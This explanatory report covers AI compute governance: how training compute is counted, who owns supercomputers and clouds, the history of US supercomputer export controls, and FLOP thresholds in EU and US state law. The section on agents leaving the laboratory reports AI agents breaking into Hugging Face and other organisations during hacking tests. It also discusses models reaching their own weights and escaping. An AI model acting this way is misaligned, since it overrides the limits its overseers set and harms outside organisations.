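# Frontier AI rules and computing power: the duties of supercomputing centres, cloud services and chip makers

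## Who builds, owns and uses the computers behind frontier AI

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. To build one, a company runs tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and governments have started to write rules about this use of computing power. Some rules bind the company that builds the model. Others bind whoever rents out the machines or makes and ships the chips, so they also concern public supercomputing centres, cloud services and server makers that have never built an AI model.

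### Training a model, running it, and counting the arithmetic

A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, which are set by training. The computer feeds the model a piece of text (or an image, or a laboratory measurement), compares the output with the right answer, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and moves on to the next piece. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. Fine-tuning is a further, usually much shorter, round of training that adapts an existing model to a specific task. A single answer takes very little computing compared with training, but the total for all answers is large. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to inference and the rest to research and training.

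All of this is arithmetic on floating-point numbers, the computer's version of numbers with a decimal point. One addition or multiplication of such numbers is a FLOP, a floating-point operation. FLOP/s is the rate at which a machine performs them. The two units look almost the same on the page and differ as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour. The total for a training run, its training compute, follows from a short formula:

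training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

The calculation includes utilisation because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) assume 40% in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The largest machine they knew of in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, which had 200,000 chips with a combined peak of about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, a 90-day run (7.8 million seconds) on the whole of Colossus comes to roughly 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Legislators set their thresholds for models in total FLOP, so a model trained on a smaller machine can cross the same threshold if the machine runs for longer.

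Speed also depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number, so a speed quoted without the number of bits is nearly useless for comparison. Traditional scientific simulation mostly needs 64 bits. AI training can use 16 or 8, and some inference can use 4, and AI chips process these shorter numbers much faster. Lux, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, opened to researchers in November 2026. Its peak speed is 317 petaflops (317 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) at 64 bits, 20 exaflops (20 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) at 8 bits and 40 exaflops at 4 bits, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*.

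The same problem affects the TOP500, a twice-yearly list that ranks supercomputers by a 64-bit test. Lux entered at No. 14, with about a sixth of the measured speed of Frontier, an older machine at the same laboratory. Entry is also voluntary, and Pilz and colleagues point out that a cloud company has little reason to take a machine off paid work to run the test. The November 2026 top ten, reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*, includes only one machine from a large cloud company, Microsoft's Eagle.

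### From chip to cluster

An AI chip is a processor for the parallel arithmetic that AI models need. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for video games. Pilz and colleagues count an unfamiliar chip as an AI chip if it handles short number formats, has circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices (the grids of numbers used in most of a model's arithmetic), has very fast memory, and has been used to train a notable model.

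A single Colossus chip would need about 49,000 years for the 90-day run above, so engineers split the work across many chips. Each chip processes part of the data, or part of the model if the whole model does not fit in its memory, and the chips constantly exchange results so that they all continue from the same numbers. The wiring between the chips matters nearly as much as the chips themselves. Lux has more than 4,000 GPUs, with eight in each server, or "node". Every GPU has its own 400-gigabit network link, and the nodes share a file store of more than 600 petabytes. A group of linked servers like this is called a cluster. National laboratories and universities have used clusters for decades for large-scale scientific computing, known as high-performance computing (HPC).

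### Four roles in one training run

In a training run at OpenAI, the hardware vendors are Nvidia, which designs the chips, and the server makers that build machines around them. The compute providers are Microsoft, Oracle and a younger specialist called CoreWeave, which acquire the machines, house and power them, and rent them out. OpenAI is the developer because it chooses the data, writes the training software and starts the run. EU law calls the developer a "provider" once it places the model on the market, a term easily confused with "compute provider". The users are the people and firms that put questions to the finished model, although supercomputing centres use "users" to mean the researchers who run jobs on the machine.

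OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they depend on; Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI. Google, by contrast, designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and at the end of 2025 it held more AI computing power than any other company. It rents some of this to customers, trains its Gemini models on some, and runs its own search and advertising on the rest. Outsiders can only estimate the split. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, the laboratory behind Gemini, has between 1.0 and 2.5 million "H100-equivalents", a unit that compares each chip's 8-bit processing speed with that of Nvidia's H100. SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI, now rents some of its capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google.

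Public bodies combine roles too. The German state of Bavaria is building Blue Swan, a cluster of 1,000 GPUs, for the university in Erlangen and the LRZ supercomputing centre. It is also developing its own foundation model (a broad model that others can adapt) for fields including health care and robotics. Bavaria's science minister, quoted in Adnkronos' *35 nuovi supercomputer NVIDIA AI per l'Europa*, presents the cluster and the model as a single project. An organisation that runs the cluster and trains the model on it is both compute provider and developer, so no contract between provider and customer divides the duties.

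### Buying time and applying for it

A commercial cloud sells computing time to customers. In infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents raw capacity, for an hour or under a multi-year contract, and runs its own software on it. A public centre mostly gives time to projects. Idaho National Laboratory's computing facility, which the US Department of Energy (DOE) opened as a "user facility" in November 2026, accepts users from industry, universities, national laboratories and federal agencies. The programme behind it gives researchers free access, according to The Vanguard USA's *INL Computing Facility Is First DOE-NE HPC User Facility*.

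Public centres measure computing time in node-hours (one node running for one hour), and Lux has 3.5 million a year. Half go to the Genesis Mission, the federal programme for AI in science. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF), which operates the machine, offers the other half for proprietary work at the DOE's user-facility rate. AMD, the chip maker that supplied Lux and helped to pay for it, also has a claim to that half. The Vanguard USA's *ORNL's Lux Supercomputer Debuts at No. 14 on the Top500* quotes the laboratory as saying that it "will be available to AMD". Both accounts can be true if AMD fills that half with its own work or finds the paying customers. Whether OLCF or AMD admits a customer will matter a good deal once the law requires somebody to check who the customer is.

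Both kinds of provider keep records, at least to bill customers or debit allocations. The basic record holds the account, the number of machines and the start and end of each job. Slurm, one of the two scheduling programs on Lux, can store all of this. The record does not include a FLOP count, which has to be estimated. At 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, a node-hour on Lux amounts to about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a single team that received the entire Genesis half of a year would have about 10²⁶ FLOP. A public centre usually also has the proposal in which the team explained what it wanted the time for. An IaaS provider ordinarily knows what its customer rented but has no such account of the purpose.

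Cloud customers pay for the computing they use, while taxpayers fund most public machines. The EU's supercomputing body and German federal and state ministries fund HammerHAI, a €55 million system in Stuttgart, according to its builder, HPE. Academics can also rent from a cloud, but Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can cost more than a university group can afford.

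### How the machines passed into private hands

In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, a public machine at Oak Ridge with 27,648 Nvidia chips. It cost about $200 million in today's money and served many branches of science. Colossus, the leader in March 2025, was nearly 60 times as fast, and its hardware cost an estimated $7 billion. Pilz and colleagues collected public information on about 500 machines from 2019 to early 2025, counting only those with at least 1% of the speed of the world's leading system when they started up. Companies owned less than 40% of the total computing power in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%, and the remainder was in mixed ownership. The speed of the leading company machines grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the leading public ones.

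The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing power by its makers' estimate, including about half of Meta's and none of Apple's, and a single new entry can move the totals. It probably understates the share that is privately owned, because companies often do not announce their machines, while governments do.

Newer figures are consistent with this, although they measure something different. Epoch AI now estimates ownership from chip sales and company disclosures instead of a list of known sites. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI does not give the public sector's share, which must fall within the other 29%, along with the shares of Chinese companies, smaller clouds such as CoreWeave, and businesses that buy their own chips. Even "sovereign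 AI" projects, Nvidia's term for computing that governments outside the US support in their national interest, appear to belong mostly to companies.

### The public sites where AI and science meet

Governments have responded by building again, this time with the companies as partners. The White House announced the Genesis Mission in November 2025. The Department of Energy leads the mission, which aims to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The first year produced 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others have contributed $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Compute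 credits are prepaid time on someone else's machines, so part of this public programme will run on private clouds.

Lux is the first machine dedicated to the mission. According to TechInformed, AMD supplied the chips and part of the money, HPE built the servers, and the original announcement also named Oracle's cloud division as a co-developer. Discovery, a larger Oak Ridge machine from AMD and HPE, is due in 2028. The DOE's nuclear-weapons agency expects two HPE machines with Nvidia chips at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, to be fully deployed in 2027 and 2028, but NNSA (2026) gives no chip counts.

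The biggest plan is also the least certain. In October 2025 Nvidia, Oracle and the DOE announced two machines for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago: Equinox, with 10,000 GPUs, due in the first half of 2026, and Solstice, with 100,000 (HotHardware, *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer*). Nine months later, a 100,000-GPU centre at Argonne was still a long way from running. The laboratory was asking companies how they might help build one, with Nvidia as anchor partner and at least $6 billion of private investment in the first 18 months (Smith, 2026, *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*). The size and the partner suggest that this is Solstice on new financial terms.

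In Europe the buyer is usually the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating states pool money for supercomputers. Its fastest machine, JUPITER in the German town of Jülich, stood fifth in the November 2026 TOP500, and a second machine of that class, Alice Recoque, should arrive in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The EU has set up 19 "AI factories" around these supercomputers to offer computing time and support to researchers, startups and small firms. IT-Online's *Europe deploys a record 35 new Nvidia AI supercomputers* (2026) repeats Nvidia's chip counts for several of the new European systems. These counts give a better idea of size than the exaflop figures listed beside them.

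| Machine | Place | AI chips | Latest reported status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge, US | over 4,000 | open to researchers, November 2026 | TechRadar |
| Equinox | Argonne, US | 10,000 | planned for first half of 2026 | HotHardware |
| Solstice | Argonne, US | 100,000 | announced October 2025 | HotHardware |
| IT4LIA | Italy | over 8,000 | in development, June 2026 | IT-Online |
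| Blue Swan | Bavaria, Germany | 1,000 | in development, June 2026 | IT-Online |
| HammerHAI | Stuttgart, Germany | over 850 | in development, June 2026 | IT-Online |
| Mimer | Linköping, Sweden | 400 | in development, June 2026 | IT-Online |

For scale, Lux comes to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. OpenAI was using some 1.7 million at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate.

The EU wants to narrow that gap with "AI gigafactories" for training and running frontier models, each with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to the think tank interface. None exists yet. The call for up to seven of them closed on 12 November 2026. Decisions are due in early 2027, and first operation is due at most 18 months after signature, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. Consortia of companies, investors and public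 bodies will build the sites, and EuroHPC and the member states will buy time on them, as cloud customers do.

### Rules on models, on computing services and on chips

The law falls into three kinds. Rules on models bind the developer and usually start to apply when training compute passes a set number of FLOP. Rules on computing services bind the compute provider, who may have to report a large cluster or run a know-your-customer check, which establishes who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the machines for. Rules on chips bind the hardware vendor and anyone who later ships the hardware across a border, and they depend on how powerful the chip is and where it is going. A US export rule in force since 19 November 2026 combines elements of the last two kinds, because it deals with customers abroad who use advanced chips remotely while the chips stay in place.

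An organisation with several roles has to check the rules for each role separately. Bavaria, for example, imports controlled American chips for Blue Swan, gives researchers time on them and trains its own model. An exemption for the model would not change the conditions on the chips.

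## Why governments regulate AI through supercomputers and clouds

To train a frontier model, a developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power. A government that wants to know who is building such models, or to stop somebody from building one, could in principle act on any of these. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that computing power is the easiest to act on because large amounts of it are hard to hide, its owner can keep others from using it, it can be measured, and only a few companies can produce it. The paper's 19 authors disagree about which rules would be desirable, and some of them are researchers at OpenAI, a company that such rules would bind.

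### Detectable, excludable, quantifiable, made by few

A data centre for large training runs can cover several football fields and draw more than 100 megawatts. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 sites of that class existed in 2023, though they acknowledge that an owner could hide one underground or inside another industrial plant. Despite the size and small number of these sites, Pilz and colleagues' list from public sources missed most of the world's AI supercomputing power. A government can demand planning files and electricity contracts, but only for sites on its own territory. A satellite picture of a data centre also doesn't show who is using it or for what. To find out, the owner would have to inspect customers' jobs and separate the AI work from everything else, which would clearly intrude on their privacy.

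Algorithms and data are much harder to withhold than chips. Once they are published, anyone can copy them with almost no effort. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. A chip has a finite capacity, and the compute provider that houses it can cut off a user by disconnecting the network or the power. The provider may have no reason to do so, however, so this control helps a government only if the law also reaches the provider. The US export rule of November 2026 addresses this gap. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, says the rule aims to prevent customers from getting round existing restrictions by remotely using data centres in third countries.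 ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's term for advanced AI.)

Computing hardware is easier to measure than its use. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and network links, while nobody has a comparable measure of a researcher's talent. A legal limit on chip speed must still name the number format, because speed varies with it. The total arithmetic in a training run is harder to measure. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that methods for doing so are not fully standardised, which weakens every numeric threshold for models based on that total.

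Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote. TSMC in Taiwan made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depended on a single company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest circuits. Nvidia's dominance now looks less complete, because Google designs its own chips, which GPU market share leaves out, and AMD has a part in Lux. But Google and AMD still rely on TSMC, so competition in chip design has not removed the manufacturing bottleneck. The finished machines are increasingly concentrated in a few American companies, which makes regulation easier for the American government and leaves most other governments with much less to regulate.

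### Supercomputer controls before AI

American officials reasoned in much the same way about supercomputers long before they worried about AI. At first the world had only a few supercomputers, almost all from US companies (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006, *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*). The machines were useful for designing nuclear weapons. Simulating an explosion requires data from real tests, so a supercomputer alone was not enough, but a country that had already tested weapons could use one to test less and conceal its progress. Western allies had restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc since 1949 through a committee called CoCom. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main producers of supercomputers, agreed to coordinate sales of the machines to other countries as well.

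Controls at the border were not enough, because the same computer can forecast the weather and help design a fighter aircraft. India's weather service bought a computer from the American maker Cray to track monsoons. Indian engineers working on a light combat aircraft reportedly asked to use it for urgent calculations and did not get access. *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021) reports that Cray cited the episode as evidence that its safeguards worked.

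Those safeguards were set out in a security safeguard plan, which the buyer signed as a condition of the export licence. *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), contains a later standard version. The buyer's security staff had to monitor the machine round the clock, approve every user, inspect programs where necessary and keep usage logs for at least two years. The buyer could not link the machine to others to raise its performance. Remote use needed permission from BIS. The plan defined the relevant access as the ability to create, load or execute a program, which excluded a bank clerk entering transactions.

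Most of these duties fell on the buyer, while the exporter supervised. The buyer had to report any suspected breach to the exporter's representatives immediately, and both the exporter's staff and US officials could carry out inspections. A cloud service that must check its customers has similar duties, but it keeps possession of the computer.

#### The relaxation of 1996 and the law of 1997

Officials measured a computer's speed in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. In January 1996 the Bureau of Export Administration, a predecessor of BIS, issued *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996). The rule deleted the word "supercomputer" from the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting commercial and dual-use goods, and sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in Western Europe and Japan could have a machine of any speed. In Tier 3,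 which included China, Russia and India, civilian buyers could have up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, while military buyers needed a licence above 2,000. The bureau expected machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS to be on sale worldwide within two years, and it saw a significant number of strategic uses for machines of 10,000 MTOPS and above.

Slower supercomputers no longer needed security plans. One of them went to a secret Israeli military site, although officials had first voted against the sale because US personnel could not enter the site, according to the Risk Report's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*.

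The new system left exporters to judge whether a Tier 3 customer was civilian, and its failures soon became public. Russia's nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers without the required licence. After two years of negotiation, the computers went to a new commercial computing centre, also in Sarov. A Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems machine to a Chinese military research institute in Changsha, and the machine was returned to the United States in November 1997.

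Congress responded that November with a section of the annual defence act that required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country. Under the implementing rule in the Federal Register (1998), the sale could go ahead if no agency objected within 10 days, and an objection turned the notice into a licence application. The department also had to check every such computer after delivery.

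GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, found that exporters gave notice of 938 sales in about the first 13 months. Agencies let 828 proceed and objected to 101; the other nine notices were incomplete. Of the 101, only 16 received a licence, all with safeguard plans attached. The department refused six and returned 79 without a decision, which had the same effect as a refusal unless the exporter applied again. Some exporters got round this by selling a machine just under the limit.

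The checks after delivery went less well. Inspectors read the serial number, looked at the room's security, and asked who had remote access and why. They completed these checks for 104 of the 390 computers exported in the first year, or 27%, and found nothing wrong. Another check, still open when GAO reported, found that a distributor had apparently sold two machines to a military user. Of the other 286 computers, 187 were in China, which allowed no visits before June 1998 and allowed them only on agreed terms after that.

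Inspections also established less than Congress had wanted. In 2000, GAO told what is now the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that inspections could detect and deter the physical diversion of a computer but, as traditionally conducted, did not verify how it was used. An inspector could confirm where a computer was without learning what it had been running. The logs in the safeguard plan mattered for this reason, and a government today might likewise prefer to rely on a compute provider that can monitor its own machines rather than on a buyer's promise to use them properly.

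#### Why the limits kept rising

McLoughlin and Fergusson trace how often officials raised the computer speed above which exporters needed a licence. The figures from 1996 onwards apply to civilian buyers in Tier 3.

| Year announced | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 |
| 1999 | 12,300 |
| 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

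Ordinary computers kept catching up with the export limits. By the 1990s desktops matched the supercomputers of the previous decade, as Johnston noted in *The Nonproliferation Review*, and the 2002 limit corresponded to a popular server with 32 Intel chips. US manufacturers argued that customers who were refused a US computer would simply buy from a foreign competitor. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because a country could link many slower, uncontrolled computers into a cluster that exceeded the per-machine limit. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he supported ending the controls altogether, but the 1997 law prevented him from doing so, and in 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 to keep it.

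The case for abandoning the export controls was weaker than it seemed. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the Stanford study behind the 1996 relaxation lacked evidence for its claim that the machines were uncontrollable. When the limit rose to 190,000, GAO objected that countries of concern had struggled to build computers of that class themselves and would now be able to buy them. The controls probably delayed some buyers while clustering was possible in theory but not yet easy in practice. GAO's figures cannot show by how much, because nobody tracked what the refused customers did next. GAO had also suggested in 1998 that manufacturers physically modify exported machines to prevent upgrades, but by its account the Commerce and Defense Departments did not examine the idea.

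In 2006 the US Bureau of Industry and Security replaced MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), its measure of computer performance, with one based on 64-bit arithmetic. It also removed the separate section on high-performance computers from the Export Administration Regulations (Federal Register, *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance*, 2006). Some of the old duties survived elsewhere in the regulations. The safeguard plan, for example, still appears in a copy dated August 2026 on CustomsMobile, an unofficial site.

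#### From the machine to its user and back

After limits on speed had become much less effective, BIS turned to restricting particular users. In February 2015 it put China's National University of Defense Technology and the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that suppliers may not serve without a licence. BIS linked their Tianhe machines, which contained American processors, to nuclear explosive activities. It added more centres in 2021, including Wuxi's. A listing does not depend on speed thresholds, but it works only for users whom the government has already identified and who buy under their own names.

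In October 2022 BIS brought back the word "supercomputer" with a physical definition. The EAR define it as a computing system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres) or less. Because this counts the whole system, a builder cannot avoid the definition by linking many small machines in one hall. The volume limit excludes chips scattered across a country.

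Anyone who knows that an item subject to the EAR will be used to build, run or repair such a machine in a listed country needs a licence, even for an ordinary component. The first version applied to China and Macau. Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) extended it to the rest of Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes Russia and Iran. Lux has three times the threshold speed at 64 bits, so a machine as fast and compact as Lux in any of these countries would fall under the control, whether it ran climate simulations or language models.

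The definition measures performance in the high-precision number formats used in traditional scientific computing, so it is a poor guide to how fast a machine runs AI. The same 2022 rule therefore included separate controls on advanced AI chips.

### Three present motives

#### Military use by rivals

BIS gives a military reason for controlling both supercomputers and AI chips. In its 2023 rule, it says it wants to limit their use for weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance, and that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design of all three. The concern was the same in the 1980s, except that it was about simulations rather than AI models.

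Military rivalry is a reason for export controls on chips, lists of forbidden users and, since November 2026, limits on remote access. The concern is where computing power goes and who uses it, so a small cluster used by a rival may be a problem even though an enormous one in Texas is not. Military rivalry therefore gives no reason to ask an American developer to test its model for safety. It also has little to do with a public centre that admits only domestic researchers, unless those researchers share their access.

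#### Dangerous capabilities in cyber and biology

A model that can help to design a pathogen or a sophisticated computer virus is dangerous whatever the nationality of its user. Sastry and colleagues doubt that it is enough to punish harmful use after it happens, as the law would for most products. Running a single copy of a model takes relatively little computing power, so regulators would struggle to find every computer that runs one. Thieves may also steal a model that its developer never meant to release. The harm can spread well beyond the place where the model is used, since a design for a pathogen is as easy to share as any other file.

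Training, by contrast, happens on a large scale and in few places. This argument supports duties on developers whose models exceed a certain amount of training compute, such as testing the model and protecting it from theft. It also supports a duty on compute providers to know their large customers, because otherwise a developer could train such a model on rented machines without any authority noticing. The argument is weakest for small specialised models. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that some of these may have dangerous capabilities despite using little compute. Biology is an obvious area to check for such models. Regulators concerned about them need a test other than training compute.

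#### Agents that leave the laboratory

Events in 2026 gave governments another reason to regulate, which concerns how developers use their own models. In July, AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests.

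Sastry and colleagues wrote in 2024 that models could cause serious harm even if used only inside the company, and that the risk might be greater there because an internal model may more easily reach private code and its own weights (the numbers that make up the model). A rule that applies only once a product is on the market comes too late to prevent this. The incidents support duties during training and testing to isolate the machines, log what the agents do, and report an escape quickly. They give almost no support for customer checks, since a cloud service that rents machines to OpenAI already knows who its customer is. The compute provider could still be useful as an outside party that can cut the network connection.

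The difference between these motives matters when a government justifies one rule by citing the purpose of another. A ban on remote access from China would not have helped against the attack on Hugging Face, and strict testing requirements for American models would not stop a foreign weapons laboratory from using American chips.

### The case against

#### Efficiency gains

Better algorithms reduce the arithmetic needed for a given ability, and better chips make that arithmetic cheaper, so a fixed limit covers fewer and fewer of the systems it was meant to catch. Earlier limits set in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) had this problem. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray of 958 MTOPS, about a quarter of the power that mass-produced multi-processor chips later offered.

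For AI the problem may be worse. Staying ahead of a military rival can be enough, so officials could stop controlling last decade's supercomputers. But a model that helps someone make a pathogen remains dangerous after a better model appears. If the regulator raises the threshold, versions of the dangerous model that need less computing power escape the rule. Lowering it extends the rule to ordinary companies and university groups.

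Supporters can reply that efficiency gains also benefit the developers with the most computing power. New abilities should therefore still tend to appear first in the largest runs, where the rules apply, giving the authorities some time to prepare before those abilities become cheap to develop. Sastry and colleagues also recommend regularly reviewing which technologies to control. This is a sound defence of thresholds as an early warning, but they will not work as a permanent barrier.

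#### Decentralised training

The modern equivalent of the old trick of linking uncontrolled computers is to spread a training run over several sites or, in the extreme case, over thousands of small machines with different owners. No single site would then look large enough to matter, and the volume limit in the 2022 definition would help little.

Long distances and slow connections delay the exchange of results between chips during training. For this reason, Sastry and colleagues do not expect phones and similar devices to be suitable for training the most powerful models. They also count computers in different places as one cluster if they work as a single system, and a law could do the same by adding up all the capacity that one customer uses. That would work well when the sites belong to one cloud company, which bills the customer for all of them, but badly when the customer splits the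 run among providers in different countries that do not compare records. Better methods for training over slow connections would make distance less of an obstacle, and it would then be more important to add up capacity across sites.

#### The cost to open science

Supercomputing centres faced this problem in the 1980s. The US National Science Foundation wanted its new university centres to accept a condition on access by Soviet and Chinese researchers. University administrators refused to sign, according to AIP's magazine *Physics Today*, and the foundation backed down. The contracts required only that the centres follow whatever policy the government eventually adopted, and one centre reserved the right to withdraw.

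The paperwork may take little time. The estimates in the 1996 rule were five minutes for each usage log and half an hour for a monthly report. The larger burden comes from turning people away and from being more cautious than the law requires. One commenter on the 2022 chip rules warned BIS that small companies unable to understand them would refuse legitimate business to be safe. BIS disagreed that the rules were that difficult but simplified parts of them. A university computing centre without an export lawyer could easily turn away a foreign doctoral student out of similar caution.

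Sastry and colleagues would exclude small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing from the rules. This would largely exempt a weather service or a physics group with a few dozen chips. It would help a centre such as Oak Ridge less, because the same large machine serves AI and traditional science, and the operator would have to tell the two apart. The exclusion also does not change the American end-use control on supercomputers abroad, which was originally written for scientific machines.

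#### Concentration of power

A government that can monitor and ration computing power can decide who builds advanced AI. It could use this control to hurt a political opponent or help a company it likes. Detailed reports on training runs would also contain commercial secrets. Large companies can afford compliance staff more easily than smaller competitors, so the rules may strengthen the large companies they are meant to restrain.

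Sastry and colleagues list centralisation among the main risks of their own proposal. They would control compute only where the danger justifies acting in advance, and with legal safeguards. Defenders can add that most computing power is already privately owned, and that without rules a few firms would make these decisions with less public scrutiny. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't address the regulator's incentives. Rules on computing power are easiest to enforce when a handful of companies own most of the machines, so a regulator that depends on such rules has a reason to accept a concentrated market that competition authorities would like to open up.

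## How training-compute thresholds are calculated and what they catch

Legal thresholds for training compute range from 10²³ FLOP in the EU to 10²⁶ in several American states. A developer therefore needs a rough estimate of its model's training compute, and in the EU it may need one before training starts.

### The thresholds and the duties they trigger

The EU's AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models. It defines the lower tier as models that show "significant generality" and can competently perform many different tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a compute threshold. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP doesn't count because it produces none of these.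 A speech model trained with the same amount of compute doesn't count either if it can only transcribe. The guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The Act itself sets the threshold for the upper tier. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁵ FLOP is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety or society.

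California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to be set by government decree.

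| Law | Threshold (FLOP) | What it triggers | What the authorities receive, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³, plus the output test | technical documentation, copyright policy, public summary of training content | documentation on request |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | all of the above, plus model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | notice within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it |
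| California | 10²⁶; heaviest duties above $500 million revenue | a public report on each new model; for large developers, also a published safety framework | serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| New York (from January 2027) and Illinois | 10²⁶, with a revenue test | frameworks similar to California's | incident reports, in New York within 72 hours |
| South Korea | 10²⁶ in the 2025 draft of the decree | risk assessment and reduction throughout the model's life | results of that work, to the science ministry |

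The EU's two-week deadline can fall before training begins. Developers book computing time for large runs well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run and to notify the Commission then if the estimate exceeds 10²⁵. If the estimate is lower, they must track the actual total for as long as they develop the model. The notice gives the total to two significant figures and explains how the developer arrived at it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

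A developer can contest the label when it sends the notice. It has to show that the model is not among the most advanced, for example with actual or forecast benchmark results. Safety measures don't help, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk, not as proof that there is none. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case. It compares the model with the best ones of the day and considers how far its training compute exceeds the threshold. A model just above 10²⁵ should therefore have a better case in 2026 than in 2024. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

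### Estimating from the model or from the machine

Developers may use any method of estimation, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may therefore have made an acceptable estimate even if the true figure is 1.04 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. The European Commission describes two methods. One starts from the design of the model:

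training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to produce an output. It then performs about four more per parameter to work out how to correct the parameters, for a total of about six.

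The Austrian regulator RTR estimates that training Meta's Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as quoted in Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. Under the formula, that corresponds to 15.6 trillion training tokens.

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to training compute. One of the Commission's unnamed examples has 3.8 billion parameters and comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is below the EU's lower threshold. Another has only 600 million parameters but comes to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 3.3 trillion for the first model.

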